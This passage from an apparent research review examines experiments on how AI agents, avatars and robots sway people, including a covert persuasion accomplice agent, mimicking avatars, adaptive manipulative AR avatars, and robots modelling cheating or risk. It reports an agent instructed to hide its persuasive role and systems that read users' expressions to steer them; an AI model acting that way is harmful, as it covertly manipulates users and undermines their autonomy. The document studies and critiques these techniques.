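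Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found a similar difference among adults. They told participants that an AI system would answer a series of moral dilemmas along with them, but a hidden operator was playing recordings in a robotic voice. On an index where a lower score means more conformity, participants averaged 1.56 when the voice gave only answers and 1.23 when it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. Participants who heard only answers from six human confederates on a video call averaged 1.12. The voice may have had less influence than the confederates when neither gave reasons partly because there was one voice and six confederates.

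A designer can also use two machines, one to present arguments and the other to show the user what it looks like to accept them. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, describe several earlier experiments of this kind. In 2019, Kaneko and colleagues found that people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent than when the robot addressed them directly. Kantharaju and colleagues had reported a similar result with on-screen characters in 2018. In 2024, Sakai and colleagues found that when people gave an opinion and then watched two robots reach a consensus, it affected their confidence in that opinion. However, Fujiwara and colleagues found in 2009 that people who faced several persuaders felt more alienated and were harder to persuade.

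In those experiments, people mostly watched from outside the conversation. Sasaki and Inaba had participants join the conversation instead. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site for a text chat in which an AI agent encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. A quarter of them talked only to this agent. The rest were joined by a second AI agent, Yuu, which took the same role as they did, as a listener. Both agents used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1.

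The persuader spoke five times, and Yuu replied each time, at first raising doubts. For two-thirds of the participants who met Yuu, the software changed Yuu's instructions at the third turn, and Yuu started to agree with the persuader. Some of these participants had first chatted briefly with Yuu about an everyday habit such as tidying, while others had not. The remaining participants had all had the chat, and for them Yuu stayed unconvinced to the end.

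Before the conversation, participants reported how regularly they ate or how much they thought about nutrition. Afterwards they said how they would like to eat in future, and the researchers measured attitude change as the difference between the two answers. The table compares each version with the persuader alone, in points on a five-point scale, calculated from the differences Sasaki and Inaba report.

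| Yuu's behaviour | Chat beforehand | Attitude change compared with no Yuu | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way at the third turn | Yes | +0.27 | No |
| Gives way at the third turn | No | −0.16 | No |
| Stays unconvinced | Yes | −0.36 | Yes |

Sasaki and Inaba emphasise that participants who had chatted with Yuu changed their attitudes by 0.625 points more when it gave way than when it stayed unconvinced. Much of this sizeable difference arose because an unconvinced Yuu reduced attitude change. Compared with participants who had no second agent, those who saw Yuu give way did not change their attitudes significantly more, and those who saw it give way without the friendly chat changed slightly less on average. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that a sceptical companion protects people from persuasion than that a compliant one makes them easier to persuade.

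After the conversation, participants also rated how far they had accepted the persuader's message at each turn. Their ratings rose sharply at the third turn when Yuu was persuaded, but not when it stayed unconvinced. Sasaki and Inaba take this as a direct sign of conformity. But during the first two turns, participants listening alongside Yuu had accepted the message less than those with the persuader alone, apparently because of Yuu's doubts. Part of the rise may have been a recovery from those doubts. Before the experiment, participants had also practised judging whether an agent had been persuaded, which may have drawn their attention to the moment when Yuu was.

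All of this happened in writing, and the researchers acknowledge that voices or avatars might produce different results. Yuu still influenced people through an example of someone changing their mind, which the researchers had staged. Yuu had instructions to help the persuader "to persuade more effectively" and not to reveal during the friendly chat that persuasion would follow. Although Yuu is a program, in one conversation it mentioned things piled up on its desk and old towels it kept for cleaning.

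Participants could see from a robot icon and the label "Dialogue Agent" that Yuu was software, but not that it was there to help the persuader. Someone unsure about the advice might reasonably have taken Yuu's shift to agreement as a sign that the arguments were good, but Yuu was programmed to agree at the third turn whatever the persuader had said.

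## Avatars that copy, nod or borrow a user's face

Yuu could only agree in writing, but an avatar with a head and a face can also copy the user's movements, nod while the user talks, or take on some of the user's features. People tend to think better of someone who has mimicked their movements, even when they haven't noticed the mimicry. Psychologists call this the chameleon effect, and it gave them a good reason to try copying with avatars.

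### The digital chameleon experiment

In *Digital chameleons* (2005), Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee of Stanford University tested whether software could produce the same effect. According to Jarrett's *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (2005), 69 students put on a virtual reality helmet and saw the head and shoulders of a figure they knew a computer controlled. The figure spoke for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy.

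For half of the students, the software tracked the head as it nodded, turned from side to side and tilted towards either shoulder, then moved the agent's head the same way four seconds later. It copied every movement, regardless of what the movement meant or what the agent was saying. For the other half, the agent's head repeated the previous participant's movements, which looked just as natural but were unrelated to the listener's own. According to *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005), the agent also blinked at random, in a pattern based on human blinking, and its lips moved with the volume of the recorded speech.

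Afterwards the students filled in a questionnaire that Zhang and Healey (2019) later reused in *Co-ordination of Head Nods*. The message was that students should always carry their identity cards, and four items covered whether the listener agreed with it and found it valuable, workable and needed. Thirteen items covered impressions of the speaker, such as how friendly, honest or competent it seemed. Another eight covered the experience of being with it, such as whether it was enjoyable or embarrassing.

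Students liked the agent more and found it more persuasive when it copied them. On average, the students it copied did not turn their heads far enough to lose sight of it, while some of the others did at times.

Bailenson and Yee left out of the analysis eight students who noticed the copying. The agent copied only about half of the 69 students, so these eight were nearly a quarter of those who could have noticed. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of unnoticed mimicry, but it removed the most observant people only from the group that was copied. If observant people are also harder to persuade, this alone would make copying look more persuasive than it is. The students also gave their ratings straight after a three-minute speech, so the result gives little evidence about whether the agent had a lasting effect on their opinions.

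Later experiments confirmed that people are poor at recognising copies of their own movements. In *Detecting digital chameleons* (2008), by Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, participants had to tell another person from a computer using only movements in a single dimension. They did worse than chance when the computer copied them, and tended to mistake the copy for the other person. In a second experiment, which used full head movements, participants were more likely to notice the copying when an agent moved like their mirror image than when it turned to its own left as they turned to theirs, or when it converted their movements into a different kind, such as a nod into a turn.

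### Attempts to repeat the result

Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, argued that virtual reality could test the chameleon effect more strictly than earlier experiments with human mimics. An actor copying someone may also smile more or make more eye contact, and usually knows what the experimenter hopes to find. Software can copy a movement after an exact delay and change nothing else.

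In the researchers' first study, participants took turns with two avatars to describe photographs. One avatar copied the participant's head and upper-body movements, with a delay of one second for some participants and three seconds for others. The other avatar played recorded movements. The 50 people in the analysis felt somewhat more rapport with the copying avatar, but the evidence was weak, and the difference would not have been statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Copying made no significant difference to trust, to how similar or close to the avatar people felt, or to how smoothly they thought the interaction went.

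Hale and Hamilton then ran a second study and registered its design and analysis in advance, which stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives a positive result. Forty people of European or East Asian background each met four avatars, two of which copied them with a three-second delay. Copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, whether or not the avatar appeared to share the participant's background. Participants also went through a virtual maze where they could approach the avatars for advice. They approached the copying avatars and followed their advice no more often than they did with the others.

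The researchers calculated that the second study had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first. That calculation assumes that the first study measured the effect accurately, but small studies with positive results often overestimate effects. For some outcomes, the data favoured no effect over an effect by less than two to one. The second study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from copying but does not rule out a small one.

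People noticed the copying less often when the delay was longer. In the first study, 11 of 36 people noticed when the avatar copied them after one second, compared with 1 of 26 after three seconds. A larger share, 8 of 48, noticed in the second study, which also used a three-second delay, perhaps because they met more avatars and had more chances to compare them. Among people who had not noticed, the delay made no significant difference to their ratings.

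Zhang and Healey failed to repeat the Stanford result in 2018, when copying made no difference to how effective listeners thought the speaker was. In 2019 they ran another experiment with 54 students. This time the speaker was usually a real person in the same room, who read out the message about identity cards while the listener saw a virtual figure. The software gave this figure the speaker's nods, the listener's nods after a four-second delay, or a previous listener's nods. When no second participant was available, the listener saw a recorded performance instead.

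Listeners agreed slightly more with a speaker who copied their nods than with one who nodded naturally. Zhang and Healey call this weak evidence because they made many comparisons, and some were likely to look significant by chance. They found no significant difference between copied nods and a previous listener's nods, the comparison that produced the Stanford result. By their count, three other studies since 2005 had found the effect, while three, including their own 2018 study and Hale and Hamilton's, had not consistently reproduced it.

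Their measurements suggest one reason copying might be unreliable. When people nodded naturally, listeners made more quick nods (over three a second) than speakers did, and fewer slow ones. Listeners may nod to show agreement or impatience, while speakers may nod for emphasis or to check that the other person is following. An avatar that copies its listener while giving a speech therefore nods like a listener, so its nods may not fit its words.

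The direction of the copied movement may also matter. In an experiment published in 2020, 117 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands talked to a virtual man called Virtuo about groceries. A hidden experimenter pressed a button to start each of Virtuo's recorded lines, but software controlled its head. For some participants, Virtuo mirrored their head movements after a two-second delay. For others, it turned to its own left when they turned to theirs, so the two heads moved in opposite directions. For the rest, it repeated a previous participant's head movements.

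People who saw the opposite movements rated Virtuo significantly lower than people it didn't copy. Mirror-like copying produced the highest ratings, but in the planned analysis they were not significantly higher than the ratings without copying. A designer who wants an avatar to be liked would choose mirror-like movement, although *Detecting digital chameleons* found this to be the easiest kind to notice. Nobody who talked to Virtuo reported noticing it.

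The Radboud researchers also questioned the older studies with human mimics. People normally copy one another a little, so an actor told not to copy has to suppress a habit and may come across as stiff. Such studies may have measured how much people dislike stiffness as well as how much they like being copied. This problem does not explain the Stanford result, where the comparison agent moved naturally, but it weakens the evidence that made an effect in virtual reality seem likely.

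### Copying by an avatar that can hold a conversation

The avatars in these experiments recited scripts or repeated what a person had said. An avatar that uses a language model can respond to what the user says, so the user can also judge it by its replies. In *Listening and Mirroring* (September 2026), Gomez, Khan and colleagues compared the two kinds of response. They built a virtual counsellor whose words came from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and 20 people had four short conversations with it about moderately personal questions.

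In two of the conversations, the counsellor copied the participant. A headset tracked the participant's face, and if they smiled or lowered their brows steadily for 30 video frames, the counsellor did the same. It also slouched when they slouched, and tilted its head when they tilted theirs by more than 10 degrees. In tests before the experiment, these responses began after about two to four seconds. Separately, the researchers varied the counsellor's language. In two conversations it acknowledged the participant's feelings and referred to details they had mentioned, and in the other two it was polite and neutral.

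| Counsellor's language | Average empathy score without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| Attentive to feelings | 50.9 | 51.7 |

Attentive language raised the scores significantly. Copying did not, although it came close to making the counsellor seem significantly more human. With only 20 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from copying. The counsellor could also copy only smiles, head tilts and slouching, and some participants did none of these. The researchers measured impressions of the counsellor and did not have it try to persuade anyone.

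The participants' comments suggest that good body language may do little for an avatar that cannot tell when someone has finished a sentence. Several complained that the AI counsellor interrupted them, sometimes when they had paused to think. One participant liked its inviting posture, while another found its first head movement eerie.

### Nods and murmurs while the user speaks

Attentive listeners tend to nod or say "mhm", which encourages the speaker to continue. In *TANDE* (July 2026), Gedeus, Good and colleagues separated these signals by having 36 adults aged 18 to 25 each hold three conversations with a female avatar about stressful events in their lives. In one conversation the avatar stayed almost still apart from speaking and looking at the participant. In another it nodded as the participant talked and gestured when it spoke, and in the third it also said "mhm". In all three, the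 same software read the participant's expression through a webcam and composed sympathetic replies.

Rapport, perceived empathy and engagement did not differ significantly between the three versions, although the researchers had predicted that people would prefer an avatar that showed signs of listening. As their favourite, 14 people chose the avatar that only nodded, 12 the still one and 8 the one that both nodded and said "mhm", while 2 had noticed no difference. Fifteen disliked the "mhm" or had mixed feelings about it, often because it came at the wrong moment or felt like an interruption.

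The timing was poor because the avatar was not responding to what people said. While the software detected speech, it gave a listening signal about once every seven seconds, with some random variation. The researchers took this rate from recordings of human conversations. Yet one participant wrote that the avatar "nodded during key emotional moments as I spoke". The nods were frequent, so some were bound to coincide with such moments, and this person mistook the coincidence for understanding. Another participant found the spoken signals "more synthetic since I knew this wasn't honest feedback".

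A nod can therefore mislead someone about whether the avatar has understood them without making them rate it higher. Gedeus and colleagues suggest that the sympathetic replies were enough on their own, and that listening signals might matter more for an avatar that said less. Language also mattered more than movement for the virtual counsellor. Both avatars used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so even fairly modest AI-written replies may outweigh these cues.

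### Copying and pupil size in Diana's experiments

In her Leiden University doctoral thesis, *Interactional beings*, Diana (2026) argues that mimicry does not always make people friendlier. She studied people copying one another, mostly without avatars. In one experiment, 27 people played an investment game with an actor who yawned, scratched and bit their lip. Those who copied the actor more trusted them no more, and if anything slightly less. In another, with 122 people, pairs whose bodily arousal rose and fell together did not cooperate better. When the players could see each other, closer matching went with less generous repayments.

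These experiments do not directly contradict the Stanford result, since they concern the person who copies and the avatar studies concern the person being copied. But Diana's explanation applies to both. The effect depends on what someone copies and in what situation, because returning a smile can create trust while returning an angry look can drive people apart. An algorithm that copies every movement will also return the user's signs of boredom or discomfort.

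Diana also tested pupil size, which people can't consciously control but designers can set to any value in an avatar. Earlier research suggested that people find faces with large pupils more trustworthy and are more honest with them. In *Can Robots Trust Us?*, Diana, Hortensius and Kret (2025) had people play a coin-toss game with a person, an on-screen avatar or a machine-like robot, each with either large or small pupils. The human partners were confederates who wore specially made contact lenses.

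Players privately predicted each coin toss and then reported whether they had been right, earning more money if they said yes. Nobody could check an individual answer, but people guess correctly only about half the time, so a group that reports many more correct guesses must include some liars. The 275 players were 75 people in Japan and 200 Europeans. About half of the Europeans were members of the public, whom the team tested in a mobile laboratory.

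The Europeans were more honest with people than with avatars or robots, while the Japanese players were equally honest with all three. Pupil size affected honesty only with the avatar. Europeans lied to it more when it had large pupils, and Japanese players lied to it more when it had small ones.

Diana suggests that Europeans thought a lie could not hurt the avatar, and took its large pupils as a sign of permissiveness. Japanese players may have been more used to artificial characters and felt that the wide-eyed avatar was watching them. The experiment tested neither explanation. *Cross-Cultural Variation in Dishonesty Toward Humans and Artificial Agents*, a preprint about the same experiment, reports that the players' physical arousal followed similar patterns in both groups, so arousal does not readily explain the difference.

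A bigger problem is that pupil size had no effect when the partner was human, even though research on people was the reason for expecting one. The contact lenses may explain this. They blurred the confederates' vision to keep them from reacting to the players, and players often found the confederates odd or unresponsive. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is better evidence that a cue can work differently in different countries than that large pupils have a particular effect. Adjusting an avatar's eyes to discourage cheating in Japan could encourage it in Europe.

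### What an avatar adds to a persuasive conversation

Most of these studies changed one feature of an avatar and kept the rest. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined whether a persuasive AI system needs an avatar at all, in an October 2026 study of 576 people in the United States. Some spoke for at least five minutes about sustainable consumption with one of four avatars: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed ordinary woman. Others typed messages to a text chatbot or had no conversation. The chatbot and all the avatars had the same facts about packaging and recycling.

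Before and afterwards, everyone chose between two equally priced products, one with less packaging, in each of four categories, such as soap and fruit. The table shows the average change in the number of low-packaging choices, out of four. The last column compares each group with the people who had no conversation, after adjusting for participants' earlier choices and characteristics.

| Conversation | Change in low-packaging choices | Adjusted difference from no conversation |
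|---|---|---|
| Whale avatar | +1.00 | +0.49 |
| Greta Thunberg avatar | +1.07 | +0.61 |
| Emma Watson avatar | +0.89 | +0.48 |
| Unnamed woman avatar | +0.94 | +0.40 |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | 0.00 |
| None | +0.57 | (comparison group) |

All four avatars had a significant effect, but the chatbot did not. The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the unnamed woman, because both had an ordinary personality and similar instructions. People who talked to the woman made about 0.4 more low-packaging choices than people who talked to the chatbot. The four avatars did not differ significantly from one another, so a famous or animal face made no clear difference to these choices.

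The woman had a voice as well as a face, and people spoke to her instead of typing. Any of these differences could have produced the effect, as Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge. People can usually say more in five minutes than they can type, so the conversations may have covered more. A voice-only version would have helped show what the face contributed. Earlier results they cite do not suggest that a visible character always helps. In one virtual reality study, an avatar increased people's sense of having company but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks, and a system called Future You had similar effects whether it used text, voice or an avatar.

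People's packaging choices were also easy to change, because nobody bought or received a product and choosing less packaging cost nothing extra. The conversations did not significantly change how much of a bonus people said they would donate to a climate cause, or how willing they were to share information about the climate. Some participants may have worked out which packages the researchers wanted them to pick, and an avatar may have made them more eager to comply.

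Two months later, 287 people returned. Before the follow-up conversation, only the whale group made significantly more low-packaging choices than people who had never had a conversation. But the whale did not do significantly better than every other avatar in direct comparisons, and some participants had talked to their avatar again in the meantime. The result therefore does not show that the effect of a single conversation can last two months.

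### Faces that resemble the viewer

An avatar's appearance could matter more if it resembled the person looking at it. The best-known evidence comes from photographs of politicians. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) used software to blend voters' faces into pictures of candidates, so that each candidate looked slightly more like the voter judging them. They ran three studies over three years with more than 1,000 voters across the United States. The candidates included George Bush and John Kerry, Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, and politicians who might run for president in 2008.

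Voters based their evaluations partly on the resemblance. Stanford University reports that the blended faces won over voters who did not know the candidate well or did not fully share the candidate's party or positions. None of the swayed voters could tell that they were looking at a blend. In *Do voters choose candidates who look like them?*, the politics site Good Authority sees the findings as a sign that appearance has limited influence on elections. The results fit both readings. Resemblance seems to matter most when people know little else about someone, which could make it more useful for an unfamiliar salesperson or an AI-generated character than for a well-known politician.

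The voters saw still pictures and evaluated the candidates in a study instead of casting real votes. An avatar that resembled the user would speak, move and react, and its words or an awkward movement might matter more than its face.

### Avatars that adapt to each user

In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (January 2026), Rosenberg, of the company Unanimous AI, predicted that companies could combine these techniques. Augmented reality glasses show computer-generated objects and people as part of the wearer's surroundings. Rosenberg expects them to show "Intellimorphic Avatars", which would change their apparent sex, clothes, accent and mannerisms to suit each user. The avatars could also add hints of the user's face, captured by a camera, to their own. He thinks people would trust such a face because it would look like a relative's.

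His main concern is that the system could try to influence the user, detect the reaction, adjust its approach and try again. In his example, a man who wants a new car is sitting in a café and overhears a couple praising theirs. The couple are avatars that only he can see, and he doesn't know that they are responding to his expression. When he looks interested in the engine, they talk more about it, and when the sound system bores him, they drop the subject.

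Rosenberg's chapter is an argument about what could happen and reports no experiment with such an avatar, though some of the components already exist. The virtual counsellor detected smiles and posture and responded within seconds, and the avatar that nodded read expressions through an ordinary webcam. But neither system was used to test which behaviour made a user more compliant. The face-blending studies support the idea that a face blended with a person's own can influence that person, but they used only photographs. Rosenberg also writes that mirroring people's gestures and speech can build rapport, which the virtual reality experiments support much less than the research on human mimics does.

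The failed replications do not refute his prediction either. They tested whether one fixed way of copying worked on average across a group. A system that learned from each user could copy the people who responded well and stop copying those who did not, so it might gain influence from a technique with no average effect. It would have to recognise from a smile or a glance that someone was becoming easier to persuade, whereas in the experiments with head movements people gave their opinions only afterwards, in questionnaires.

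## Robots as examples of generosity, risk-taking and cheating

A robot can set an example for someone who is under no pressure from a group. Bandura's theory of learning by observation suggests that people might copy the robot, at least if they expect the same action to turn out well for them. Researchers have studied such influence in sharing, helping, gambling and cheating. In several of their experiments, however, the robot urged people on or reacted to them instead of demonstrating the behaviour, so the results are weaker evidence of copying than they first appear.

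### Sharing after a robot shares

*Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (Peter, Kühne and Barco, 2021) tested copying most directly. In the study, 61 children aged 8 to 10 took turns with a robot in a game against a computer. After each of the four rounds, the children could give away some of their stickers. Children who saw the robot share generously gave away more than those who saw it share little.

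The generous robot made children more likely to give something away, but only in the first round. Its effect on how much they gave was clearest in the last round, so surprise at seeing a robot share probably doesn't fully explain the effect. Children who saw the generous robot also thought that more of their peers share. They apparently took the robot's behaviour as evidence of what other children do, although they may have wanted to please the robot as well.

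This is a single small study. Every child in it saw a robot share to some degree, so it cannot show whether the generous robot made children share more or the other robot made them share less. A bad example may well have some effect. *Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents* (Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which children who had watched a robot behave antisocially shared less in a dictator game, where one player decides how to divide something with another.

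*Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism* reports two studies in which software agents from the participants' own group were generous to members of another group. The adult participants did not copy this generosity in either study. In the first, they also became less cooperative towards the agents. In the second, the agents used machine learning to stay on good terms with both groups, and participants no longer withdrew their cooperation. Favouritism towards their own group still fell in both studies because of reciprocity, the tendency to return generosity, so generosity can spread from machines to people without imitation.

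### Helping after the robot has gone

Hu and colleagues tested whether people whom a robot had helped would then help someone else. In the study, 401 adults in the United States played an online game, lasting about 14 minutes, in which players collected tokens in a grid of rooms. Each participant played four 90-second rounds, each with a different partner. The partner was either a robot, shown as an icon on the screen, or apparently another person. Software produced these "people" by replaying the movements of earlier players.

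During each round, one of the two players got stuck in a room. The other could free them by going in, but gained nothing by it. The instructions did not mention that anyone could get stuck. Two-thirds of the participants got stuck in the first two rounds, and their partners always freed them. In the last two rounds, their partners got stuck. The remaining participants never got stuck, and could free their partner in all four rounds. The table shows how many participants helped in the last two rounds.

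| Who had helped the participant | Who needed help | Helped in round 3 | Helped in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot | A person | 66.7% | 73.9% |
| A person | A person | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Nobody | A person | 34.3% | 37.3% |
| A robot | A robot | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| A person | A robot | 51.5% | 64.7% |
| Nobody | A robot | 32.9% | 35.7% |

Hu's participants were about twice as likely to help a person if a robot had helped them earlier, and a robot's help had about as much effect as a person's. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) similarly concludes that behaviour drives cooperation in groups of people and AI agents, and that it matters little which members are human. The paper also describes a "machine penalty", meaning that people tend to cooperate less with AI partners than with human ones. Consistent with this, Hu's participants helped robots less often than they helped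 people.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the robot's help may have modelled how players should behave, but they also offer other explanations. Reciprocity was the most common reason participants gave for helping (27%). Getting stuck and being free again a few seconds later also taught people that this could happen and how a partner could help. The most common reason for not helping was not having noticed the problem (32%).

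To deal with this, the researchers repeated the analysis without 45 people who had never helped and said they had not noticed or known how, and the pattern remained. However, someone who worked out the rules only in the fourth round would still count as having failed to help in the earlier ones. A useful study would have participants watch a robot free somebody else, since they would then have its example without owing it anything.

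The effect continued after participants moved on from the robot, since they had a new partner in every round. It showed no sign of fading between the third and fourth rounds, but it had to last only a few minutes, which is too short a time to say much about habits.

Other experiments have found that a robot's conduct can affect how people later treat someone else. Hu and colleagues describe one by Higashino and colleagues (2023), in which people encouraged others differently depending on whether a robot had earlier encouraged them politely or impolitely. In another, by Erel and colleagues (2022), people's behaviour towards others depended on whether robots had included them in a ball-tossing game or left them out. The first result looks more like copying, while the second could reflect a change of mood.

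Unfair treatment by a machine may also affect how people later treat each other. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm in a dictator game were less willing to punish an unfair person in a later task. The experiments did not include a fair or neutral algorithm, so contact with any algorithm might have had the same effect.

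To find out whether such effects last, researchers would need to bring participants back after days or weeks, as Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did with people who had talked to avatars about packaging. They would also need to keep participants away from the robot in the meantime.

### Taking risks beside a robot

A robot might also influence people just by being there. In *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2021), Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues tested this with 180 psychology students, mostly women, whose average age was 21. Each student inflated 30 balloons on a computer screen by pressing a key. Every press added a penny to the balloon's value, which the student could collect at any time but lost if the balloon burst.

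A third of the students played alone. Another third played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. The rest also played beside Pepper, but it urged them on when they stopped before 50 pumps or when a balloon burst, with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?"

The silent robot made almost no difference. The median number of pumps was about 1% higher with it than without it, and the median number of bursts was the same. Students whom the robot urged on pumped 22% more, burst 38% more balloons and earned 16% more money than those beside the silent robot. The statistical test for pumps seems to have treated every press as a separate event, although presses by the same person aren't independent. This makes the difference in pumps look more certain than it is. The difference in earnings was also statistically significant, and the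 test for it doesn't have this problem.

The students earned more because the robot's advice was good. A balloon was equally likely to burst on any pump from the first to the 128th, so a player who always stopped after *n* pumps would earn an average of *n* × (128 − *n*) / 128 pence per balloon. That is about 23 pence for 30 pumps and 30 pence for 50, and it peaks at 32 pence for 64. Anyone who usually stopped well short of 50 would have earned more by following the robot's advice. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can persuade people to be less cautious in a game when they are being too cautious, but not that it can persuade them to take a risk that is bad for them.

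The silent robot had no effect on risk-taking, whereas in earlier research people took more risks when other people were simply present. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that people worry about what human onlookers think of them, but may not feel that a silent robot is judging them.

The results after a burst are less clear. Students who played alone typically made 19% fewer pumps on the next balloon than on the one that burst before it. Those beside the silent robot made 6% fewer and those whom the robot urged on made 13% more, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that bursts did not make students more careful when either robot was present. However, they tested whether each group's change differed from zero, and did not directly compare the students beside the silent robot with those who played alone. The silent robot may have made people slightly less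 responsive to bad luck, or the difference may be due to chance.

Pepper did not inflate a balloon itself in either version. The experiment tested the effects of a robot's presence and encouragement, so it does not show whether people would take more risks after watching a robot take them.

### A robot that looks pleased or sad

A robot can also encourage or discourage people without speaking. Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, studied this in a pilot with 22 children aged 6 to 11 from one school in Paris. Each child designed a necklace with QTrobot, a 63-centimetre-tall robot with a screen for a face. The child chose a bead and showed it to the robot, which looked happy or sad. The child could then put the bead on the necklace or choose another.

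The robot showed happiness by smiling, raising its arms or both. It showed sadness by frowning, lowering its head and arms, or both. A hidden operator timed the reactions to suit the child's pace. The researchers had set a partly random order of happy and sad reactions for the 12 turns, so the reactions did not depend on the beads.

Children replaced the bead in 124 of 132 turns (94%) when the robot looked sad, compared with 15 of 132 (11%) when it looked happy. A face alone worked as well as a face and body together, but the children nearly always acted on the robot's expression, which left little room for the body to improve the result.

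This difference is too large to attribute easily to chance, even in such a small study. The children's reasons for responding are less clear. Zibetti and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have felt sorry for the robot, wanted to please it or taken its expression as a request. The researchers had presented the necklace as a joint project and the robot contributed only its reaction, so a child could reasonably have thought that changing the bead was part of the game. Nothing was at stake either, since one bead was as good as another.

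The robot's reactions worked more like the encouragement in the balloon game, but without words. They were not modelling, because the robot did not choose any beads for the children to copy. But emotional displays do not always make people more cooperative. Zibetti and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Becker and colleagues that used a game where players entrust each other with coins. People trusted an emotional robot less than a neutral one and cooperated with it less.

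### AI and cheating

An AI system can contribute to a person's dishonesty as a role model, adviser, partner or delegate. A role model behaves dishonestly where people can see it, and they may copy it. An adviser recommends dishonesty. A partner cheats with a person for their shared benefit, and a delegate cheats on the person's behalf. Role models and advisers may change what people think is acceptable. Partners and delegates make it easier for people to do what they already want to do, and to feel less guilty about it.

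The evidence is stronger for some of these roles than for others. Advice to cheat makes people more dishonest whether it comes from an AI system or a person, and telling them that an AI system wrote it doesn't prevent this. Delegating a task to a machine can also make people much more dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher die rolls, which nobody else could see. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. When participants instead told a machine what to aim for, using a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let them ask for a dishonest result without saying how to get it, and they had no dishonest example to follow.

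The closest evidence on role models comes from people copying other people. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule following*, 7,033 online workers chose between two paths in a maze. A rule required them to take one path, but they had a strong incentive to take the other. Most obeyed, but seeing others break the rule made people more likely to break it. It made no difference whether the rule-breakers belonged to the participant's own group.

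In *If you Cheat, I Cheat*, Ayub, Hu and colleagues (2021) asked 78 college students to take turns sorting cards with Baxter, a two-armed robot that did not cheat. The students expected extra course credit if they and the robot each sorted ten cards correctly within seven minutes. A hidden operator kept the robot too slow to reach ten, which gave the students a reason to cheat.

Each student first watched a confederate, presented as another student, do the task. The confederate either followed the rules or broke them by looking at the next card, playing out of turn and sorting cards for the robot. In both cases, the experimenter then congratulated him on earning the credit. Students who had seen him cheat were significantly more likely to cheat themselves. Having a clear list of the rules in front of them made no significant difference.

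Some students also cheated in ways the confederate had not shown them, such as sorting the same card again after hearing that it was wrong. His example may therefore have suggested to some of them that cheating was acceptable, or at least that they would get away with it.

It is uncertain whether a robot could give the same impression. The maze experiment gives some reason to think so, since people followed rule-breakers from outside their own group, although those outsiders were human. A robot has no grades or reputation to lose, so a student could learn little about the danger from its example, and people may assume that someone programmed its behaviour. Children might distinguish less between robots and people, since the sticker-sharing robot changed their beliefs about other children.

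A robot's mere presence also seems to do little to prevent cheating. Ayub and colleagues cite a field study by Forlizzi and colleagues in which people behaved more dishonestly around food marked "reserved" when a robot was watching it than when a person was. They also cite work by Petisca and colleagues in which people cheated at a game as much beside a robot as they did alone. Both findings are consistent with the balloon game, in which the silent robot had no effect.

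A robot may have more influence if it reacts to what people do. In *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction*, people were less likely to lie on the next turn if the robot had looked at them just after a lie. Being looked at after telling the truth had no such effect. The participants may have taken the look as a sign that the robot had noticed the lie. They were not facing a physical robot, and one in the same room could have a stronger or weaker effect.

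People can also copy a machine without knowing that it is one. For example, an online trader might imitate a profitable but manipulative pattern of trades, believing that a person made them when an algorithm did. Any tendency to discount a machine's example would not protect the trader in this case.

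## Robots that steer people by how they move

A robot can also steer people directly, by pointing the way, setting off in one direction or taking up space they need. Some of the best-known research on this is about robots that guide people out of burning buildings.

### Following a guide robot through smoke

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had just lost its way. The participants, most of them college students, expected to read an article and fill in a survey. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled the brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", that led them to a conference room. In some sessions it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

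Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the robot, now lit in red and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was nearby and had exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it go wrong. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 people started, but two never left the room and the researchers removed two more. Because only 13 people were in the unreliable robot group, the true rate of following it could still be about 75%, even though all of them did.

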